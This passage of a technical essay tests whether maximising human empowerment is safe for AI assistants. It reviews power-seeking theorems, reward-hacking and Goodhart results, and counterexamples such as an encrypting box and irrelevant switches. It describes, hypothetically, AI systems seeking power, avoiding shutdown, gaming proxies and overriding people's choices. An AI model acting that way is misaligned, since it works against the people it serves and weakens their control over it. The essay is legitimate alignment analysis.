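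Thorstad distinguishes what would help an agent achieve its goals from what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. People have preferences about how they get power as well as what they do with it. These preferences can disappear in the patient limit, because a wrong done once doesn't affect a long-run average unless later states record it.

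He also doubts that reshuffled goals reveal much about real agents. A person could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reshufflings of the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that doesn't make a person with ordinary morals likely to harm her. The four-fifths figure in the hub example is likewise a probability for a goal drawn at random. An assistant with good evidence that the school-leaver loves the farm shouldn't send them to university just because most other possible goals would favour going.

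The count also depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. He thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can reply that a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's states similarly because they are much alike, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states. Or they can accept the result, in which case designers could keep AI systems harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter.

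This problem affects empowerment directly. Suppose we replace the left state in the hub example with a sealed building of twelve connected rooms. There are now 16 resting places, 12 of them in the building, so three quarters of reward functions favour going left. Empowerment is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, inside the building and 2 bits at the hub, so an empowerment maximiser goes left too. But if the person sees no difference between the rooms, all twelve have the same reward, which averages 1/2, and the assistant has given up a choice worth 4/5 to gain about 1.58 bits.

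Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources, and Thorstad objects that the formal results do not support this claim. Cannell's examples of what everyone needs, such as wealth and influence, are largely resources, so the theorems cover less of his case than they might seem to. Thorstad also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without further assumptions about how designers build AI systems, agents converge on only a few aims: preserving options, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance.

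The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see the complete state, and Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. Turner has since become more critical. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about this work, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He thinks the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in training, and he points readers to follow-up work that moves away from optimal policies.

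Turner's criticism weakens premise 2 only slightly, because the premise is about the best plans for a given goal, not how a trained system comes to have a goal. The criticism matters more for using the theorems to predict what a trained assistant will do. The hub example doesn't depend on how reward works in training, so it would be a problem for premise 2 even without his criticism.

### Shared means and shared outcomes

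A reader of Cannell's post compared changes in a person's values to water running downhill. Some water collects in a pond near where it began, but many rivers lead to the ocean, where the water keeps no trace of its source. The reader feared that an empowering AI would change people in this second way until a human, a sadist and a machine that wanted only paperclips all ended up wanting power.

Cannell replied that the water should flow in the other direction, because the future branches like a growing tree, and that the best path is generally different for each starting point. He added that the reader might as well say all organisms end up the same because evolution selects them all for reproductive success.

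This is a reasonable answer to the fear that empowerment would make everybody alike. A nurse and a fisherman would take different steps to become more powerful, since they have different skills and live in different places. But it doesn't help with the hub, where the agent, the starting point and the surroundings are all fixed and only the goal varies, so the assistant needs to know what the person wants to choose an exit.

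Agents may even use the same means to produce opposite outcomes. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which each region of a universe contains bits. An agent can ruin a good bit to gain a unit of energy and use that energy to restore a spent bit elsewhere. Suppose one agent values each good bit in the north at 2 and each one in the south at 1, while a second agent has the opposite values. The first ruins southern bits to restore northern ones, gaining 2 and losing 1 each time, and the second does the reverse. Both need energy and get it the same way, but each destroys what the other values most. An assistant that knew only that its user wanted energy could not tell which region to protect.

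### When the person makes the last choice

Cannell's claim is much stronger when the assistant stops at the hub and the person chooses an exit, because the assistant then doesn't need to know the person's goal. The average loss over possible goals is 1/30 with three exits and about 1/10,000 with 98. But a person who wanted only the left state could still lose nearly everything.

That loss occurs because the person can't go back. If there were a road from the hub to the fork, a patient person could choose among all five resting places and average 5/6, the same as the true optimum. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − β times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.99, that is at most 0.01. An assistant that knows little about a person's goals therefore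 does the least harm when the person can undo what it does.

The assistant also has to let the person leave the hub, although leaving reduces their empowerment from 2 bits to 0. An assistant that only maximises empowerment would have a reason to stop them from leaving.

Finally, the person must be able to find the exit they want. Cannell's cryptocurrency example raised the same problem. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which going left gives an agent a choice of two permanent states, both easy to find. Going right gives it a choice of three, but two are hard to find because nearly all of an astronomically large number of actions lead to the third.

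With independent, uniform rewards, a perfect chooser averages 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. A person who can't find the hidden states still averages 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right. An assistant that assumed perfect choice would take this person right and leave them worse off. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows how to carry out, and for this person it is higher on the left.

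## When does more empowerment provably mean more of what a person wants?

Extra options don't help someone who can't use them, so any guarantee about empowerment has to include an account of how people choose. Myers and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem with such an account in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They present the theorem as the first formal link between maximising a person's empowerment and maximising their reward.

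### A theorem about imperfect choosers

The assistant in the theorem maximises effective empowerment, the influence a person's actions have under the person's actual behaviour:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,I(A_t;S^{+}\mid s_t)\Big]$$

A_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the current state, β is the discount factor, and S⁺ is the state at a randomly drawn later step. The draw moves forward from step t and stops at each step with probability 1 − β, so S⁺ is on average 10 steps ahead when β is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Unlike channel capacity, the formula has no maximum over ways of behaving, which makes it easier to estimate because an assistant sees only what people actually do.

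The theorem models the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

$$p(a\mid s)\propto e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$$

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and κ measures how rational they are. (In the paper, κ is β and the discount factor is γ.) Suppose there are two actions, and Q is 1 higher for the better one. A person with κ = 0 picks the better action half the time, one with κ = 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and one with κ = 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time.

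Myers and colleagues make three further assumptions. The person's goal is random: a fixed amount of reward is split among the states, and every split is equally likely. The person can eventually reach every state. And the discount factor is close enough to 1, so the person is extremely patient. The rewards also shrink in proportion to 1 − β, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 however patient the person is. Under these assumptions,

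$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where J is the person's expected total reward, averaged over all the goals they might have, and e is about 2.718. Information is in nats in this formula, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Turned round, the inequality puts a floor under the average reward: J is at least (e/κ)√E.

The proof has three steps. The first shows that a very patient person's current actions reveal no more about their distant future than they reveal about their goal. This is because the distant future depends on the person's long-run habits, which depend on their goal, and hardly at all on what they do now. A signal cannot gain information by passing through another stage, a result called the data-processing inequality. The second step limits how much the actions can reveal about the goal. When someone chooses noisily among options whose values lie between 0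 and 1, their choice carries at most (κ/e)² nats about what they want, or about 0.14 nats when κ is 1. The third step brings in the person's expected reward, J, by multiplying κ/e by it before squaring.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose a person with κ = 1 has two actions. Their goal makes one worth 0.1 and the other worth nothing, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. Their choice reveals roughly 0.00125 nats about the goal, but the formula in the third step allows only 0.00037. The theorem can still be true because it concerns only the limit of extreme patience, where differences between single actions fade, though that limit causes a separate problem.

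### What happens as patience grows

One example is a world with two rooms, where a person chooses at every step which room to be in next. One room is worth x and the other 1 − x, where x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Here κ is 1.

Each action determines where the person is one step later and nothing after that. The chance that S⁺ is exactly one step ahead is 1 − β. When this chance is small, the action carries about (1 − β)²/2 nats about S⁺. Summing over all steps multiplies that by 1/(1 − β), so effective empowerment is about (1 − β)/2 nats, and it vanishes as β approaches 1:

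| Discount factor | Effective empowerment (nats) | Floor on average reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The inequality fails at a discount factor of 0.9, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem covers only discount factors close enough to 1. The inequality holds at 0.99 and above, but the lower bound it gives is very weak. A person with no control at all, whose room depended on a coin toss, would also average 0.50, which is well above that bound.

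The person in this world chooses almost at random anyway. Because rewards shrink with 1 − β, one step in the worse room lowers their reward by at most 0.01 when β is 0.99, and a person with κ = 1 picks the better room at most 50.25 per cent of the time. We could make them choose sensibly again by raising κ in proportion to 1/(1 − β), but the floor is divided by κ, so it would still fall to zero as β approaches 1. The same happens in any finite world where the long run doesn't depend on the starting point.

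Whether the inequality holds also depends on how the rewards are defined. Myers and colleagues' printed formula subtracts a constant from every state's reward. They say this makes the rewards average zero, but it doesn't. Their proof also uses totals between 0 and 1, which requires leaving the subtraction out. If we correct the formula so that rewards do average zero, the inequality is false in the two rooms. At β = 0.99, its left side is about 0.07 and its right side is about 0.0003.

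The proof also needs a strong form of the assumption about reaching every state, in which the distant future doesn't depend on the current action. This excludes any choice that a person can't undo. Suppose a very patient person with κ = 1 chooses once between two permanent states. Their effective empowerment is about 0.69 nats, so the inequality would guarantee a reward of about 2.3, but the maximum is 1. A person at the hub could lose nearly everything through an irreversible choice, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where an assistant's mistakes matter most.

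### A floor under an average

Even if someone found a version of the theorem that gave a useful lower bound on reward, the bound would apply only to the average over possible goals. An assistant serves one person, and an average reward of 0.5 could mean that half of all possible people get 0.9 and the other half get 0.1.

The average also treats every split of reward among the states as equally likely, which no real population would match. Myers and colleagues note that the argument works for some other distributions of goals, but in general needs a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. To apply it, a designer would have to know something about what people want, and empowerment was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

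The guarantee gets weaker as people get better at choosing. If effective empowerment is 0.04 nats, the guaranteed minimum is 0.54 for a person with κ = 1 and 0.054 for a better chooser with κ = 10. One would expect the reverse, because a good chooser gets more out of the same options.

Nor does raising a floor necessarily raise what stands on it. Take a person with κ = 2 and two invented assistants:

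- Assistant A gives the person 0.09 nats of effective empowerment. The floor is 0.41, and the person's average reward is 0.45.
- Assistant B gives the person 0.01 nats. The floor is 0.14, and the average reward is 0.70.

Assistants A and B both satisfy the inequality. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would behave like A, although the person does much better with B. The inequality rules out high effective empowerment combined with very low average reward, but it doesn't imply that the more empowering of two assistants is the better one.

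The two rooms show a simple way such a reversal can happen. A person who always goes to the room they know they like gets the most reward possible, but once their habit is known, their actions give no new information, so their effective empowerment is zero. A person who picks rooms by coin toss has more effective empowerment and less reward.

### When two scores never disagree

Other researchers have proved theorems about proxies in general. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected total while lowering the expected total of the true reward. They prove that if an agent may choose any policy, including one that acts at random, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial. (The same holds if the true reward is itself indifferent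 among all policies.)

A proxy has to get the distances between outcomes right as well as their order, because expected reward is linear. It is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a person, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The order is the same, but the proxy scores getting the middle outcome for certain at 0.6 and a 55 per cent chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise) at 0.55. The person would prefer the gamble, which is worth 0.55 to them, over the certain outcome, which is worth 0.5.

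The theorem still applies if the agent is restricted to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. If the agent is instead restricted to a finite list of policies, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

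Unhackability is a stricter standard than immunity to Goodhart's law. It covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no optimiser would compare, and Skalse and colleagues describe it as arguably too strict. Their theorem rules out one possible guarantee without showing that optimisation will do harm.

The theorem applies if a designer calculates the person's empowerment in each state once, using a fixed model of the world, because the result is an ordinary reward function with a fixed number per state. But a person's influence often depends on what the assistant will do next. Someone in front of a door that only the assistant can open has 1 bit of empowerment if the assistant will open it on request and 0 bits if it won't, even though the state is the same. A score that depends on the assistant's own policy is not a fixed reward, so the total is no longer linear and the proof doesn't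 apply. Effective empowerment is one such score, because it depends on how both the person and the assistant behave.

Escaping the theorem isn't much of an advantage, because a simpler argument needs no linearity. Suppose a person might have either of two goals, and the goals rank two of the assistant's policies in opposite orders. Channel capacity doesn't depend on the person's goal. It therefore either ranks the policies wrongly for one of the goals or gives them the same score. To be unhackable for every possible goal, it would have to be indifferent wherever any two goals conflict. (Effective empowerment is a partial exception, since a person's behaviour reflects what they want.)

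### How far apart the two objectives point

Agreement on every policy is a strict requirement, so we can instead measure how much two rewards differ. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference as an angle. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is an arrow pointing towards the policies that earn more reward. They measure the angle between the two rewards' arrows after removing the parts that don't affect how policies rank.

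If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward at first. When it reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The agent changes direction again at each new face, and true reward may start to fall there too. Karwowski and colleagues optimised randomly generated proxies in grids, trees and random environments, and true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The problem was milder for less patient agents. This counts somewhat against Cannell's view that looking further ahead closes the gap between proxy and goal, although their proxies were random and had nothing to do with power.

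These results apply when empowerment is a fixed score for each state. In the hub example, an agent can end up in any of five resting places, and empowerment is 2 bits at the hub and 0 elsewhere. For a perfectly patient person who wants only one particular exit, the angle between empowerment and their true reward is about 104 degrees. If an assistant starts out equally likely to put them in any of the five places, they have a one-in-five chance of getting what they want. As the assistant optimises empowerment harder, that chance falls steadily from the start until it reaches zero.

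Karwowski and colleagues also prove that an agent can avoid any such fall by stopping early, if an upper limit on the angle is known. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, for example, the agent should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below half of its greatest possible value. The rule prevented a fall in every one of their experiments, but the agent missed out on between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement or from the data used to learn the proxy. For empowerment, that would mean asking people what they want, because nobody can rule out an angle above 90 degrees with no information about a person's goal.

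### What the score leaves out

A proxy may also omit some of the things a person cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute falls to its lowest possible value, because the robot can always gain a little by moving resources from omitted attributes to included ones.

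One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero and the site begins with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, maximizing it gives about 7.1 of each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

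The loss is moderate in this case because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have enough room to fall. The loss then occurs with any incomplete proxy and any optimisation method.

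The theorem applies to human empowerment if empowerment leaves out something the person values and always rises when the attributes it does include rise. Cannell concedes that it leaves out short-term pleasures, though a defender could argue that it leaves out nothing, because health, friends and knowledge all affect what someone can do. By Cannell's own account, an assistant that pursued only empowerment would be optimising an incomplete proxy. Whether that does unlimited harm depends on how badly things can go for a person while their power keeps growing.

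Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, in which case a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility does. Or the person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on what matters most to them at the moment. The second remedy guarantees gains if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its objective. The last condition is a form of corrigibility, which Cannell considers unnecessary if the objective is right.

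### When the largest errors take over

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which is implausible for empowerment. A person who uses up their options to get what they want does well on the goal and badly on the metric, so the goal and the discrepancy move in opposite directions.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. When goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting harder on the metric raises the goal without limit, even though the metric and the goal become less correlated among the top options. They call this benign. Dependence between goal and discrepancy changes only how fast the goal rises. If the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, each extra point on the metric eventually brings 0.8 points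 of the goal when the two are independent, 0.71 when their covariance is 1, and 1 when it is −1.

In the second case, the goal has a thin tail, the discrepancy has a thick one, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. Raising the threshold on the metric then drives the expected goal toward its minimum of zero. Perhaps surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one tail and to an eighth with a thinner one. Judging a proxy therefore requires knowing where large errors occur as well as how common they are.

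Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use both sets of results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default because human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many aspects of them unconstrained. They add that nobody can find in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, since that would require knowing the true goal. The second claim is better supported than the first, because not knowing how an error is distributed is no evidence that its tail is thick, and the theorems cover only a few families of distributions.

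Majka and El-Mhamdi's two cases don't directly fit channel capacity, because both let the metric grow without limit and channel capacity has a maximum. But a maximum on the metric doesn't limit the discrepancy. If a state scores 2 on empowerment and is worth −1,000 to the person, the discrepancy is 1,002. The discrepancy can be very large wherever a highly empowered person can be in a very bad situation. Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point also applies, since a designer who knew where empowerment starts to do harm would already know a lot about what the person wants.

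### The ceiling on capacity

Actions can't convey more information than there are sequences of actions to choose from. With |A| actions and n steps there are |A|ⁿ sequences, so n-step empowerment is at most n log₂|A| bits. For someone with four buttons, that is 2 bits for one step and 20 bits for ten. (One line in the proof by Myers and colleagues has log(n|A|) instead, which would give only 5.3 bits for ten steps.)

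This ceiling distinguishes empowerment from an objective such as a company's share price, which an AI system could try to push up forever. Once every sequence of actions reliably leads to its own outcome, more resources can't raise the person's empowerment score. Harder optimisation then changes nothing, so the proxy meets the standard for immunity from that point on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also requires a proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, and empowerment no longer does.

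The protection begins only when empowerment reaches its ceiling, and a person may lose a lot before then. Suppose the states an assistant could choose are worth an average of 2 units to a person when they give 0 bits of empowerment, 6 units at 1 bit, and 4 units at the ceiling of 2 bits. The assistant does no further harm after reaching the ceiling, but the person would have been better off on average if it had stopped at 1 bit.

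Real actions are also never perfectly reliable, so an assistant may approach the ceiling without reaching it. Two buttons that fail 1 per cent of the time give about 0.92 bits. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1 per cent gives 0.989 bits, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent gives 0.9985. The gains soon become tiny, but a strict maximiser would sacrifice any amount of what its score leaves out to get them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers a proxy like this because its conditions allow a score with an upper limit, as long as the score keeps rising towards it. An assistant that treated 0.99 bits as good enough would avoid the problem, but part of the safety would then come from the instruction to stop.

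A long horizon makes the ceiling even less relevant. Four actions over 1,000 steps allow up to 2,000 bits, or more than 10⁶⁰⁰ distinguishable outcomes. No assistant could give a person that many, so the number of actions would never limit it. The ceiling protects best at short horizons, where Cannell's argument is weakest. An assistant could also raise the ceiling by giving the person more actions to choose from, unless its designers fix the list in advance.

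Even an assistant that achieves the maximum empowerment score has no reason to prefer one state with that score to another. Suppose it can arrange a person's surroundings in 1,000 ways that all give the maximum score, and the person would be happy with 10 of them. Something other than the score must then determine the choice, such as which arrangement is easiest to reach or which one the search finds first. If that factor is unrelated to what the person wants, their chance of a good arrangement is 1 per cent, and a more capable optimiser wouldn't improve it.

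## Can empowerment rise while people get nothing they want?

An assistant that computes empowerment exactly may still choose an arrangement that is useless to the person it serves, if many arrangements give that person the maximum empowerment. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gave an example in which the assistant forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions, and the encrypted result decides the fate of the universe. This person has as much influence over the future as anyone could, but has no idea how to use it.

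### The encrypting box

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret key. With the same key, two different messages never produce the same scrambled text, because otherwise the recipient couldn't tell them apart. Suppose the person types a string of 128 zeros and ones, which is then encrypted with a key they don't know, and each of the 2¹²⁸ possible results brings about a different future. Each string then leads with certainty to its own future, so the person's empowerment is 128 bits, the most that 128 binary choices allow. But without the key, they can't tell which strings lead to good futures. If one future in a million is good, their chance of getting a good one is about one in a million whatever they type.

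The commenter drew two lessons from the box. The first is that most rules that give every action its own result don't let anyone shape the future according to their values. The second is that the box may score higher than a world the person would choose, because people sometimes want to limit their own power. They may want others to have some of it, fear that it would corrupt them, have already arranged things as they like, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Adding a button that destroys the sun to a panel with four useful buttons raises empowerment from 2 bits to about 2.32.

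Cannell has a partial answer to the sun button. An assistant that looks far ahead would count the empowerment that a slip would destroy, and might leave the button off. This answer doesn't help a person who simply wants less power than they could have.

His answer to the cryptocurrency problem was to count only the states that a person could realistically reach. That excludes the fortune, because almost no string that someone might type would unlock it, but it doesn't exclude the box, because every string typed into the box changes the universe. The person can reach all of those futures but can't choose among them. To exclude the box, a measure would have to depend on whether the person could bring about an outcome they had picked in advance, and attaining goals isn't part of the definition of empowerment.

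### From attaining goals to bits

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how the two are related. In their model, a person pursues one of N goals, and an observer who considers all N equally likely watches what happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing:

$$\mathrm{Rev}=I(G;\xi)=H(G)-H(G\mid\xi)$$

G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory, the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. H(G) is the observer's uncertainty about the goal before seeing the trajectory, and H(G | ξ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each goal leads to a different trajectory, the observer ends with none, and revelation is 2 bits. If the person behaves the same way whatever they want, revelation is zero.

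The main theorem puts revelation in the middle of a chain:

$$\text{floor from attainment}\;\le\;\text{goal revelation}\;\le\;\text{directed information}\;\le\;\text{empowerment}$$

The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts a rate of correct guesses into bits. Suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people attain the goal they pursue 90 per cent of the time, this guess is right at least 90 per cent of the time, and an observer who guesses that well can't be very uncertain. When e is the share of attempts that fail,

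$$\mathrm{Rev}\;\ge\;\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The last term allows for the other N − 1 goals when it is wrong. With four goals, 90 per cent success guarantees about 1.37 bits of revelation, 50 per cent guarantees 0.21, and 25 per cent, which is no better than chance, guarantees nothing. The argument requires that no trajectory satisfies two goals, or the observer's guess would be ambiguous. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the floor in terms of individual power, a score built from the probabilities of attaining each goal.)

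Directed information, a measure taken from a 1990 paper by James Massey, captures how much influence a person's behaviour has. Ordinary mutual information can mislead when people react to events. If someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, their actions carry information about the weather but don't affect it. Directed information avoids this by counting, at each step, only how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next state once the earlier states are known. It is therefore a form of effective empowerment. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so revelation, the information the trajectory gives about the goal, can't exceed directed information. Directed information is larger than revelation when people also act randomly in ways their goal doesn't explain.

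The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the possibilities.

This chain makes a low empowerment score informative. If someone with 0.5 bits of empowerment is equally likely to want any of four incompatible things, their average chance of getting what they want is at most about 65 per cent. But a high score doesn't guarantee any success, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show why with two constructions small enough to check by hand. They report that Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, carried out the paper's derivations under one author's direction, though the authors take full responsibility for them.

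### Influence over things nobody cares about

People care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. Any detailed description of the world includes far more facts than anyone's goals depend on, and empowerment counts influence over all of them.

In the first construction (Proposition 2), a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. There is also a board of seven switches, which none of the goals concern. The assistant can either let the person reach any of the goals but freeze the switches, or leave the switches working but block the way to every goal.

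With the goals open, the person can reach any of four goals at any of three steps, or never reach one. That makes 13 possible trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. With the board open, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step. That makes 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore opens the board, and the person's chance of reaching their goal falls from 100 per cent to zero.

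This is a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. An assistant that has only considered opening the goals gives the person everything they might want, but one that searches further finds the board, raises the score and leaves the person with nothing they want. The unrestricted claim that empowerment is immune to Goodhart's law is therefore false, even when the assistant computes empowerment correctly.

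Cannell often answers counterexamples by saying that the horizon is too short. That reply fails here because the gap grows with the horizon. At 10 steps the board gives 30 bits and the goals give 5.4, and at 100 steps they give 300 and 8.6. With four goals, five switches are enough for the board to give more bits than the goals at every horizon. The board also gives more under the original definition, which counts only final states instead of whole trajectories. After three steps, the person can leave the board in 64 different positions, which is 6 bits, but can only be at one of the four goals or at none of them, which is about 2.3 bits.

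The construction depends on forcing the assistant to choose between opening the goals and opening the board. If it could open both, and reaching a goal ended the episode, the person would have 804 possible trajectories, or about 9.65 bits, so the assistant would open both. An assistant with unlimited resources might give people influence over everything, including what they care about. A real assistant has limited time and money, and giving people control over trivial details is often the easiest way to add bits. A free choice among a million careers provides only about 20 bits, less than control over 21 light switches.

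A person could have the maximum empowerment score with only a blank text file. Suppose their actions are keystrokes on a keyboard with 32 letters and symbols. Each keystroke carries at most 5 bits, so fifty carry at most 250. If the file saves every keystroke, each sequence leaves a different text, and the person scores the full 250 bits. Someone locked in a cell with a reliable computer would therefore have the highest score that this set of actions permits. Friends, money and freedom to leave couldn't raise it, and a strict maximiser wouldn't make the computer any less reliable to provide them. Over a longer horizon, the assistant would have to keep the person alive and able to type. Counting bodily movements instead of keystrokes doesn't solve the problem, because a device could record those too.

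Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the same objection to methods that measure the variety of states a person can reach, and to the effective empowerment that Myers and colleagues maximise. The objection is less convincing against effective empowerment, because people who ignore the switches have none when the board is open. When the goals are open, and people with different goals go to different places, their effective empowerment averages 2 bits. An assistant that maximised it would therefore correctly open the goals, as long as people left the switches alone. But a person who can't reach any goal might start flipping switches out of boredom, and choosing among the eight possibilities at random would give them the full 9 bits of effective empowerment.

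### Every goal on the wrong button

The second construction (Proposition 3) has no irrelevant switches. Every outcome is something the person might want, but the assistant has mixed up the controls, so pursuing one goal delivers another.

Suppose a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers the right one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails without giving any clue to what they wanted. An observer learns the goal completely in nine cases out of ten and nothing in the tenth, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is changed so that each goal produces the other's outcome, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. The floor from attainment falls from 0.53 bits to zero, because it depends on whether people get the goal they were pursuing.

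Relabelling the goals doesn't change empowerment, because its definition contains no goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no quantity unaffected by such relabelling can guarantee any level of success. The result also applies to goal revelation, which they don't propose as an objective.

A set of control panels illustrates both failures. The first panel has four buttons, and each delivers one of the four things a person might want. Another has ten switches for ten lamps that nobody cares about, and the person can set all ten at once. The last has the same four buttons as the first, but each delivers something other than what is written on its label. In this example, the person presses the button labelled with their goal and ignores the lamps.

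| Panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of getting what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons that work | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Ten irrelevant lamps | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Four miswired buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the lamps. One that maximised goal revelation would reject them, but it couldn't tell the working buttons from the miswired ones.

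There are 24 ways to connect four buttons to four outcomes, and each gives 2 bits of empowerment. In nine of them, no button produces the outcome on its label. If an assistant picked a wiring at random, a person who trusted the labels would get what they wanted a quarter of the time. With ten buttons there are about 3.6 million wirings, and the chance falls to a tenth. The encrypting box has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and connects them to futures in an order that nobody can discover.

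### How often the scores disagree

A single counterexample can show that empowerment isn't immune to Goodhart's law, but not how common the problem is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated environments that weren't designed to produce the problem. In each state, a person had eight actions and wanted one of five outcomes. The simulation randomly set the probability that each action would lead to each outcome, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The main run covered 1,000 environments with 50 states each.

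The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which goal revelation accounted for 0.497, and the lower bound from attainment was 0.274. Goal revelation fell well short of the 2.32 bits an observer needed to identify the goal for certain. Most of the shortfall, about 1.69 bits, came from unreliable actions, which let different behaviour lead to the same outcome. Another 0.14 bits were missing because two goals called for the same action in a third of the states.

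In this set-up, ranking states by the floor gives the same order as ranking them by the person's average chance of success. Kendall's tau between the empowerment and floor rankings was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair of states and 0 means that they agree on half. So in about 21 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, the more empowered state offers the lower average chance of success.

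Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state out of 50 in 57.8 per cent of cases, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor ranked at about the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation ranked at about the 98th for empowerment. These percentiles are encouraging for someone who maximises success and hopes to get empowerment as well, but an assistant that maximises empowerment needs the state with the highest empowerment to rank high for success, which they don't measure.

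The correlation between empowerment and revelation weakened as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The real world has far more of both, but three environment sizes are too few to extrapolate from.

The simulations also favoured empowerment by design, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome was something the person might want, unlike the lamps, and the person always knew which action was best, so miswiring could not mislead them. Each episode lasted one step, so the results don't test Cannell's claim about long horizons.

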